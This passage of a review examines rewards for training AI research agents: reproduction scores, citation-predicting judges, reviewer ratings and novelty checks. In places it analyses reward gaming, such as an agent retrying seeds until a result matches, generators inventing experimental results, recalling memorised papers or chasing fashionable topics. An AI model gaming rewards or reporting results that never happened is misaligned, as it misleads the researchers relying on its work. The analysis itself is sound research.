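Using reproduction as the reward means assuming that the paper is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. If the 5-point gain in the invented example was a fluke, an honest agent fails the result match leaves, while a less honest one can keep trying random seeds until one matches. If each seed has a 5% chance of matching, trying 20 seeds gives a 64% chance of a match. Rerunning the script on a clean machine wouldn't expose this if the script hard-codes the lucky seed, but rerunning it with new seeds probably would.

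Most developers avoid the problem by choosing reliable papers. CORE-Bench takes its tasks from a site whose projects are already known to run. Falck and colleagues chose highly cited work, and they expect a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate and agents that report it honestly. REPRO-Bench, a social science benchmark, deliberately includes weak papers and asks the agent to rate how reproducible each one is. Rewarding correct ratings would at least let an agent earn reward for reporting that a paper doesn't hold up.

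Memory causes the opposite problem, because an agent may succeed by recalling an answer instead of working it out. The original code for nearly all PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources, but no monitor can block what a model learned in training. The papers date from 2024, so recall may account for part of the 2026 scores. Falck and colleagues found that every agent did worse on more recent papers, which would be consistent with recall, although recent experiments also tend to need more compute. They argue that contamination matters little for their tasks because no model was trained on the process that produced a figure, especially under a one-hour limit.

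Altered papers are a stronger test because no published figure contains the answer. Falck and colleagues had a language model change the dataset or the claim in ten papers, and Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 resulting tasks. However, nobody had compared the judge's scores with human grading on tasks of this kind.

### Careful work on someone else's question

Training on reproduction rewards probably develops skills that training on competition scores doesn't. Papers leave out many details, so the agent has to infer them. It also has to notice when a result looks wrong and decide which parts of an experiment it can scale down. Falck and colleagues see reproduction as a first step towards original research, and point out that many human researchers start the same way.

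But someone else has already chosen the question, the method and usually the comparison that would settle it. Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and value to the people who set the goals. In both kinds of training, the policy can earn as much reward from a minor paper as from a landmark one, because each rubric is scored out of its own total. Developers could give important papers more weight, but they would need some other way to identify them.

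## Scientific Judge: predicted citations as the reward

Citation counts are an obvious way to tell landmark papers from minor ones, and Tong and colleagues used them to build a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It produces two models. *Scientific Judge* reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which one has more citations. *Scientific Thinker* proposes research ideas and earns reward when the judge ranks them above rival ideas. No stage involves running experiments, so the reward is based entirely on predicted impact.

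They want to teach what they call scientific taste, the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. To justify learning it from citations, they appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. On this view, a citation count is a joint verdict of many researchers.

### Pairs of papers with known citation counts

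Raw citation counts favour older papers and fields where people cite a lot, so Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar publication dates. They started from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 100 and 75 citations, for example, don't make a valid pair, because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics and about 10% from computer science.

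The judge is an ordinary language model that writes out its reasoning and then answers A or B. Training used GRPO with eight sampled answers per pair, and each answer earned 1 if it named the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check this reward against a citation database until the judge starts comparing unpublished ideas, which have no citations.

### How well the judge predicts citations

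To keep the order of the papers from affecting the result, Tong and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, in both orders, and give credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, so much of its improvement must come from no longer answering by position.

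Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.7% on the main test of 1,000 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without any such training. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show which is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%). The original March version of the paper reported 80.6% for the 30B judge, almost five points ahead of the best general-purpose model in the comparison. The August revision changed the data as well as the comparison models, but the smaller lead suggests that general-purpose models are getting better at this task without being trained specifically for it.

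The main test is also easier than the training data, because the test pairs differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. The 82.7% therefore measures how well the judge separates clear successes from much less successful papers. Eight ideas from one generator, all responding to the same paper, are probably much closer in quality.

Another problem is hindsight. Most of the test papers are old enough for the underlying model to have read about their later success. When the judge compared a paper on 3D data with the one introducing Open3D, a popular software library, its reasoning stated that Open3D had over 10,000 citations. That is recall (or invention), not foresight. Tong and colleagues address this with papers from 2025, and they also test the judge on other measures of success. The results for the 30B model are:

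| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result on 2025 papers is good evidence against simple recall. Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on the 194 pairs of papers published from September to December, after the underlying model's release. But the citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, so this test covers only the first 7 to 19 months of a paper's life.

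Some of the judge's skill carries over between fields. When the team trained a 30B judge only on computer science, its accuracy rose by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 points in physics. With the full training data, it rose by 9.8 and 16.8 points. The larger gains may partly be due to the full data containing nearly ten times as many pairs, but a good part of what makes a physics paper highly cited is probably specific to physics.

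The high score on peer review partly reflects easy pairs. The papers in each pair come from the top and bottom 10% of submissions by average rating, and their ratings differ by a median of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. One example pairs a theoretical paper rated 10 with one rated 0. The Altmetric result is harder to interpret, because a judge that had learned only what gets attention would also do well. Tong and colleagues present the result as evidence that the judge's skill transfers to other community signals, but they acknowledge that Altmetric scores measure attention rather than quality.

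Two sets of paper pairs test whether the judges have learned only which professors and broad topics are popular. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers are linked to the same computer science professor, quarter and subcategory. In another set of 245 pairs, a text-similarity model matched the papers more closely by topic. Training still raised the accuracy of both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so they have probably learned more than popularity.

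### A tournament of four ideas

The generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The judge then compares every idea in the group with every other idea, as in a round-robin tournament. An idea's reward is its win rate:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{comparisons won}}{\text{number of ideas} - 1}$$

In an invented example, the original paper trains a small model on mathematics and skips the problems that the model already solves. The generator proposes four follow-ups, and the judge makes six comparisons:

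| Idea | Wins against | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a general framework for choosing training problems | B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B: skip solved problems but recheck them later | C, D | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C: apply the method to medical questions | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D: find out when skipping problems does harm | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Training makes ideas like A much more likely and ideas like D much less likely. If the judge had preferred D to A, A and B would both have earned 0.67, and C and D 0.33. The advantages would have been 1, 1, −1 and −1, so a single verdict can erase A's lead over B. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight ideas, which take 28 comparisons. The judge was their 4-billion-parameter model, which scores 77.3% on the main test, rather than the 30-billion-parameter model, which scores 82.7%.

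Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. This makes overoptimisation hard to notice. Developers using an execution reward can watch the average rise and compare it with a separate measure of quality, but with a tournament they depend entirely on an outside evaluation.

A tournament with an even number of ideas also can't end in a complete tie, because six wins don't divide equally among four ideas, nor do 28 among eight. When four ideas are equally good, some still rank above others, and GRPO reinforces the difference even if it came from a quirk in the judge.

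### What the generator's wins show

Tong and colleagues tested the generator on 200 papers not used in training. The trained and untrained versions each proposed a follow-up to every paper, and three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea had more potential. The trained 30B generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. Tong and colleagues also compared its ideas with those of the three voting models. It won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 58.5% with GLM-5, but only 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Training raised its average win rate against the three from 30.3% to 54.2%.

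A panel of LLMs decided these wins by voting, and each was prompted, like the reward model, to judge which of two papers has the higher citation count. The wins therefore show that the generator learned to write proposals that language models expect to be cited, but not whether people would cite the resulting papers. In the panel's defence, Tong and colleagues report that its majority vote picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time.

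They also trained a generator using the untrained 4B model's judgements as the reward. It won 73.0% of comparisons with the original generator, where 50% would mean no improvement. The untrained judge therefore accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained, or almost three quarters. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5 points, and 12.5 points on the later papers. The citation data probably helped, but most of the measured improvement came from optimising against a language model's existing predictions of what people cite.

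Nobody ran any of these ideas. Tong and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest implementing a subset.

### Scoring an idea for a given research goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that a judge comparing whole abstracts can respond to surface features, such as how a paper words its results or how popular its topic is. So their reward model instead reads a research goal and an idea for reaching it.

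To build the training data, they had a language model read about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. For each paper it wrote one paragraph on the goal and one on the method, leaving out results, comparisons and claims of superiority. Each paper then went into one of five bands according to its citations per year:

| Band | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | up to 0.32 | 0 |
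| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.50 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5.00 |

The reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, predicted the correct band for 48.0% of held-out papers and was at most one band off for 90.6%. Random guessing would be correct about 20% of the time, and GPT-5 without fine-tuning was correct 27.7% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the 82.7% for Scientific Judge, because choosing among five bands is harder than choosing between two papers with very different citation counts.

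Kale and colleagues then fine-tuned a generator, another Qwen3-8B, to write the original papers' ideas from their goals, and trained it further with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the generator proposes four ideas for one goal. If the reward model puts three in the medium band and one in the high band, the rewards are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.75, and the last idea gets an advantage of 1.73. If it puts all four in the same band, they tie and the generator has no reward differences to learn from, whereas a tournament would have ranked them.

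Giving the reward model the goal doesn't ensure that it learns to judge the idea. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the data never paired a highly cited idea with an ignored one for the same goal. The reward model could get much of its accuracy by recognising goals that attract citations. A simple statistical model that counted words in the goal alone got 34.5% of the bands right, and adding the idea raised this to only 36.2%. But during reinforcement learning all four ideas share a goal, so GRPO subtracts any part of the reward that depends only on the goal. Training then depends on how well the reward model tells apart ideas for the same goal, which the 48.0% doesn't measure.

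Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for not comparing several ideas for the same research goal, but their own data also lack such comparisons. Tong and colleagues match papers by narrow subject category, which removes much of the advantage of a popular topic. Kale and colleagues leave that advantage in place, though they fix a different problem that Tong and colleagues do not.

### An evaluation that tries to be less circular

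Kale and colleagues took three steps to make their evaluation less circular than grading a generator with its own reward model. They trained the reward model and the generator on different papers. They used other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1) as evaluators. The evaluators compared each generated idea with the idea in a published paper that had the same goal.

The evaluator sees the goal, the real idea, its citation band and the generated idea. It has to decide whether the generated idea would make a contribution comparable to or greater than the real one, and its instructions tell it to answer no when in doubt. The impact rate is the share of about 7,500 generated ideas that pass:

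| Evaluator | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

The final model scores well above the other two with all three evaluators, which is the most convincing part of the result. But the scores differ so much between evaluators that 51.66% is not a reliable estimate of the share of ideas that match published work. That share is a fifth with GPT-5.1 as the evaluator and four fifths with GPT-4.1. The paper also reports a score that gives more credit for matching highly cited ideas, but the printed values are lower than its formula allows for that many successes, so the plain impact rate is safer to use.

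This evaluation is less circular than asking the reward model's own question again, but only the published idea has a citation record. Nobody knows how many citations the generated idea would get, so the verdict is still a language model's opinion, which there is some reason to doubt. When Kale and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the citation bands of real papers from the goal and idea alone, it got 23.9% right, barely better than guessing. The evaluators have an easier task because they can compare the generated idea with a real one, but nobody has checked their verdicts against ideas with known outcomes.

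The examples suggest that added detail may also explain the gain. The trained generator's ideas contain more named modules, stages and loss functions, and the evaluators' instructions ask for specificity and a clear mechanism. More detail can improve an idea, but it can also make an ordinary idea look more thought through.

### From finished papers to untested ideas

Both methods assume that a model that predicts the citations of finished papers can also identify which untested ideas deserve a reward. One reason to doubt this is that a finished paper's abstract usually reports experimental results, which a proposal doesn't have yet. In one correct prediction, the judge favoured the paper on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, over one on formal verification, partly because the Kimi k1.5 abstract claimed performance matching OpenAI's o1.

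Scientific Thinker's instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, so it describes successful experiments that never took place. In one example, it proposes a new exploration bonus for reinforcement learning and reports that the method finds more correct solutions across mathematics, code and science. The original model also invented results, so the training didn't cause the problem. But the reward doesn't penalise invented results, and might favour ideas presented with the most impressive ones.

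A judge that perfectly predicted the citations of published papers could still reward the wrong idea. Suppose an ambitious idea has a 10% chance of working and would get 200 citations if it did, while a modest idea has an 80% chance and would get 40. If failures get none, the ambitious idea would average 20 citations and the modest one 32. But Scientific Thinker would write both abstracts as if the ideas had worked, so the judge would compare 200 with 40 and reward the ambitious idea.

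The judge learned from papers that mostly reported success, because researchers rarely publish failed ideas, so it had little chance to learn how likely an idea is to work. A citation reward also gives the policy almost no incentive to produce code that would run. The execution reward in the nanoGPT experiments had the opposite problem, because crashes weighed so heavily in it that the policy settled on safe changes.

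Kale and colleagues stripped results from the reward model's training data, which removed the most obvious clue. The data still lack failed ideas, since every idea comes from a published paper. Removing results also didn't stop their generator from inventing them. Its instructions forbid performance claims, but one of its ideas, for detecting fake faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets.

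Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that citations reflect an idea together with its execution, writing, timing and authors, and that a reward model trained on citations inherits this bias. Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM4Impact* that a paper's text and its network of authors, venues and references both help predict its citations. Much of this bias may average out as noise over 720,341 pairs, since the judge can't learn to favour famous authors if nothing in the abstracts reveals their fame. The bias remains wherever the text does reveal such factors. When the judge correctly picked Google's Gemini 2.5 report over a paper on extracting structured information, its reasons included "brand power", which has nothing to do with the merit of an idea.

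Li and Chen also tested how an ordinary LLM judge handles ideas without results. For each of 26 early research ideas, the judge compared two later versions: the one the researchers went on to carry out, with its results removed, and an untested rewrite by a language model. The judge's overall preference was close to even. It chose the researchers' version in 13 cases and the rewrite in 10, and contradicted itself in the other three. However, it found the researchers' version more novel in 19 of the 22 cases where it gave a consistent answer. The rewrites were longer, which may have helped them, and carrying out an idea doesn't prove that it was the better one.

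*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. A language model generated 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023, half of them with the help of a literature search. Jiang matched the ideas to similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most successful match. Among the ideas based on a literature search, those that the judge rated higher for impact tended to have slightly lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.225). For novelty ratings, the correlation was −0.291. Among the other ideas, there was no clear relationship between ratings and scores.

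This is a small study with one judge, which was not trained on citations. The generator's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the generator appeared to anticipate. As Jiang acknowledges, the method also undervalues original ideas, because an idea that nobody else pursued scores zero. But the result is a reason for caution about the untrained judge in the earlier experiment, whose preferences were enough to produce a 73.0% win rate. A generator's ideas can score much higher with such a judge without getting any closer to the research that people later publish and cite.

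Tong and colleagues accept that their evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact, and propose adding judgements of whether an experiment is feasible. The judge generalises well to new papers, other fields and other measures, but all of these tests used finished papers. A more relevant test would combine the two teams' methods by removing the results from the matched pairs and measuring how accurate the judge remains. If its accuracy stayed near 80%, the case for rewarding untested ideas would be considerably stronger, though the test would still include only published ideas. To find out how often the ideas the judge picks work, someone has to carry them out, as researchers have done for a set of ideas from language models and people.

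### Fashionable topics

Papers on popular topics collect more citations partly because more people are writing papers that could cite them. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) examined which internal features of a language model help predict citations. Some features concern the type of paper, since surveys and literature reviews get cited more. Others concern specific emerging technologies, and naming one in the title or abstract makes a paper easier to find.

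Scientific Judge's written reasoning follows the same pattern, with repeated references to whether a topic is trending, how broad the audience is and whether the work comes with a well-known model. These criteria are sensible for predicting citations, and Tong and colleagues praise the judge in the Kimi k1.5 example for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". When used as a reward, though, the same preference gives the policy an incentive to avoid niche subfields, however good the idea is.

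The tournament limits this effect somewhat, because all eight ideas respond to the same paper and none can win just by belonging to a popular field. But the prompt allows the generator to move to other tasks and problems. Given a paper on financial reasoning, the original model proposed a way to deal with incomplete data. The trained model proposed real-time adaptation to market events with an online version of GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro voted for the second idea partly because its methods were "trending". In another example, Gemini described the trained model's proposal as better branded.

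Tong and colleagues reply that they match papers by subject and date, and that the judge improves even on pairs with similar topics. They acknowledge that these controls can't remove every bias. The controls do show that the judge has learned more than which topics are fashionable. But it's still unclear how much of the generator's improvement came from choosing fashionable topics, because nobody compared the topics of its ideas before and after training.

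A reward based on fashion could also reinforce itself. If many research agents were trained on similar citation data, they would propose similar work, and their papers would cite one another. A judge later trained on those citations would learn to rate work on the same topics highly.

### Recognition that comes late

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over all future years. Their training labels use the citations it has collected so far. The difference may be small for a paper from 2010, but the label for a paper from late 2024 covers about a year of citations.

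Suppose one paper gets 40 citations in its first two years and 5 a year afterwards, while another gets 10 and then 30 a year. The first paper leads after two years, but after four the second leads by 70 to 50. A pair labelled after two years would teach the judge to prefer the wrong paper, and more such pairs would only strengthen that preference. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

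Kale and colleagues exclude papers published after 2024 and divide each paper's citations by its age. This makes old and new papers easier to compare, but it assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, so a recent paper that is slow to gain citations is still placed in a low band.

A fixed, longer window is another option. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts citations over the first five years from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers published in 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the real counts. A five-year window excludes papers from the last five years, which is a long time in machine learning, so *MIRAI* also trains on shorter windows to include recent papers' early citations. Five years is still too short to capture the impact of work that becomes useful only a decade later, once the right hardware or data exists. When the predictor was used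 to guide idea generation, an LLM judge preferred the guided ideas to unguided ones by only 4 to 3.

### Whether citations measure worth

Even if lifetime citations could be forecast perfectly, they might not be the right thing to maximise. People cite the Open3D paper because they use the software, and they cite surveys to avoid listing fifty papers. Both kinds of paper are useful, but neither has to contain an important idea. Li and Jacobson note longstanding criticisms that researchers can manipulate citation metrics and that the metrics disadvantage early-career researchers. They also predict PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers but still measures influence within a network of authors.

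The appeal to Hume is weaker than it looks, because Hume's judges were supposed to consider a work's merits, while researchers may cite a paper because they used its dataset, disagree with it, or are following a convention. But expert reviewers are expensive and often disagree about ideas that haven't been executed. Li and Chen cite an earlier study in which experts agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, where chance would give about half. Citations are a noisy record of what thousands of people found useful, but they might well be better than one reviewer's opinion.

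Both teams accept that citations are imperfect. Kale and colleagues say that factors such as visibility, field norms and institutional advantage distort them, and suggest adding reproducibility, software adoption and clinical relevance as signals. They also warn that people could use such models to produce ideas optimised for attention or citations at the expense of scientific value. Tong and colleagues want their models to assist human judgement, not replace it.

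The distortions matter more in a reward than in a forecast, because training amplifies whatever the reward model overrates. A careful replication or a negative result can save other researchers years of effort and still get few citations, so a generator trained on predicted citations would probably stop proposing them.

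## What happened when judged ideas were carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out 43 ideas, 24 from a language model and 19 from people. Reviewers had first rated the ideas as written proposals and preferred the model's. After researchers had spent about 100 hours on each idea, new reviewers gave the model's ideas much lower scores, while the scores for people's ideas barely changed on most measures.

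### The first review

The ideas and the first ratings came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which 49 experts in natural language processing each wrote one idea on a topic such as bias or factual accuracy. Every idea had to concern prompting, changing the instructions a model receives instead of training it, because such projects need little hardware. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were distinct, and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell human and AI proposals apart only half the time, no better than chance.

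The 79 reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas probably weren't the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and the writers ranked their ideas, on average, in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

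The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but very weakly with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, barely above chance, and the best LLM judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

For the second study, researchers named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher a human-written or model-written idea from those topics, without saying which. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished. One dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons.

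People spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on model ideas. This might suggest less effort on the model's ideas, but reviewers rated the code equally good and the papers about equally faithful to the original proposals. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviews per project:

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas: before → after | Model ideas: before → after | Difference in change | p-value |
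|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The model's ideas had significantly larger drops in score than the human ideas on every measure, after correction for testing several measures. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. They were ahead on all four measures after execution, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted as one data point. When each review counted as one data point, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but that test probably overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

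Luck may have enlarged the drop. Before execution, the executed model ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for the model's ideas in the full review study. The executed human ideas had started slightly below the human average. If those differences were noise, the scores would have moved back towards their averages whatever the experiments showed. If the full-study averages are used as the starting scores, the gap between the changes in the model and human effectiveness scores is about 1.1 points, not 1.8. That is still large on a scale where most ideas score between 3 and 6.

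### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the project would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". After execution, almost every review discussed the results. For example, the model's "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low overall score because it hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

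Reviewers of the finished papers also criticised missing baselines, unsuitable measures and methods that used too much compute, which the first reviews had rarely mentioned. A more careful judge could catch some of these problems in a proposal. One model-generated idea, for instance, relied on a dataset that didn't exist. But even a careful judge can't tell from a proposal whether a sensible method will beat a simple one.

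Six of the model's ideas proposed studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. In one case, a plan to recruit native speakers had been a main reason for the idea's high excitement score, and its absence became a weakness. Excluding these six ideas left the results almost unchanged.

The second reviews are better informed than the first, but they are still opinions, and they reflect the writing and analysis as well as measurable results such as the gain over a baseline. Even the novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by a point, although running an experiment doesn't change how closely an idea resembles earlier work. Reviewers may have found overlaps once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have led them to judge everything else more harshly. Ideas that lost more on effectiveness did tend to lose more on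 novelty (a correlation of 0.43).

The results also concern ideas about prompting, generated by a 2024 model. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for either the review study or the execution study. A newer comparison, *IdeaTaste* (2026), found that reviewers rated AI proposals 20 points below recent human papers on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. The human papers had an advantage because they came from projects that had reached publication. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the review was only partly blind.

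### A reward based on the first review

Developers choosing between the two sources of ideas would have picked the model based on the first reviewers' scores, but probably the people based on the second reviewers' scores. A judge that sees only proposals can therefore rank ideas incorrectly.

For training, though, the average drop matters less than whether the first scores ranked the model's ideas correctly, because GRPO cancels any error that is the same for every idea in a group.

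Scores given to ideas before execution mostly did not predict the scores given afterward. Among the 24 model-generated ideas, the correlation between the two was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.02 for novelty, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that the earlier scores put about 55% of pairs in the same order as the later ones, and −0.32 means about 40%. A policy trained on excitement scores like these would, if anything, learn to propose ideas that reviewers found less exciting once they saw the results.

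These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on so few ideas. The true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.54, and noisy reviews push any correlation towards zero. The study found no sign that the first reviewers, who were experts and spent about half an hour on each review, could tell which of the model's ideas would turn out well, but it doesn't prove that judging proposals is useless.

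This also limits what developers can gain from making LLM judges agree with experts. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared the preferences of 14 LLM judges with those of 105 researchers, and the judges agreed with the researchers on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%. But the researchers had also seen only proposals, so even a judge that matched them perfectly would make the same mistakes. A judge that matched the experts in the 2024 study would have preferred the model's ideas.

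### HindSight: looking for the idea in later papers

Carrying out ideas is slow and expensive. Jiang, whose judge gave its highest novelty ratings to ideas that later scored slightly worse, avoided this by checking whether other researchers had published something similar. The method, HindSight, turns each idea and each of 27,589 later papers into a list of numbers that represents its content. A paper counts as a match if its similarity to the idea is at least 0.96. Each matching paper then gets a score:

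$$\text{paper's score} = 0.6 \times \text{scaled citations} + 0.4 \times \text{top venue}$$

Scaled citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most cited. The last term is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it has no match.

Ideas based on a literature search matched a later paper 81% of the time, compared with 42% for ideas written without a search, and their average score was 2.5 times as high (0.297 against 0.119). The LLM judge rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the ideas written without a search higher for novelty and impact.

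Jiang's examples suggest this happened because ambition raised the judge's ratings more than practicality did, as in the first human review. A proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning several agents got 8.0 from the judge but was too broad to match any paper. A specific proposal for speeding up image generation got 7.33, below the median, and matched a paper with 53 citations. For the ideas based on a search, the judge's feasibility rating was the only one that rose with the HindSight score (correlation of 0.25).

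HindSight is a weaker test than carrying out the ideas. The median score for ideas based on a search was 0.403, which almost certainly means 0.4 for the venue and 0.003 for citations. So a typical idea's score depends mostly on whether something similar appeared at a big conference, and very little on its impact. The similarity measure is also crude. Papers and ideas about AI nearly all have similarities between 0.91 and 0.98, and the advantage of the search-based ideas ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 times depending on where Jiang set the threshold. Two texts on the same topic can pass the threshold even if they propose different methods.

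The negative correlation with novelty is also hard to interpret. Original ideas that nobody else pursues score zero, so even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation. Of the eight correlations that Jiang tested, only the one with novelty would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Jiang proposes HindSight as a target for improving idea generators. Grand language would inflate its scores less easily than an LLM judge's. However, a policy that had seen the later papers in training could earn the reward by recalling them. Even a policy that hadn't seen them would learn to propose work the field was about to do anyway.

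### Can research systems tell what is new?

Many automated research systems check an idea's novelty before spending compute on it, and developers could use the same check as part of a reward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing checks in two ways. First, they disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal, in four versions ranging from a change of tense to a complete restructuring. A check should reject a disguised paper if the original is in its collection of earlier papers, and accept it otherwise. Second, they gathered 400 generated ideas that a check should accept, because each contained a contribution that, according to a language model, researchers published only later.

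| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the 2024 review study | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
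| ClaimNov (new) | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most checks that catch copies also reject many ideas that researchers later published. Some of the figures depend on pass-or-fail rules that Liu and colleagues added for the test, because ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI Scientist v2 had none. With the best possible threshold, ScholarEval would catch 359 copies but reject 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

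Many of these checks would give a policy little to learn from if used as rewards. If each idea independently has a 96% chance of being rejected, all eight ideas in a GRPO group fail about 72% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. A check that accepts everything also provides no signal. AutoResearchClaw's keyword check would be worse, because a policy could pass it by paraphrasing existing papers. The check caught 90% of the lightest disguises but none of the other three kinds.

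Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims, finds the closest earlier claims for each, and uses a language model to judge whether one paper already contains the core of the idea. A proposal can therefore build on known work and still pass. They suggest using ClaimNov as a reward, but their human audit casts doubt on this. People compared 45 of the supposedly new ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers and judged that 17 had already been done. ClaimNov accepted all 17, and CoI-Agent rejected only two. So the checks with few false alarms can detect a disguised copy of one paper but often miss ordinary repetition of earlier work. Only one person judged each idea, and experts often disagree about such cases, but a policy trained on ClaimNov could probably still earn its reward with unoriginal ideas.

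Human novelty ratings aren't fully reliable either. The first reviewers in the 2024 study looked for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers. But people find more overlap when they look only for that. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, and the people who wrote the source papers were asked to confirm the cases.

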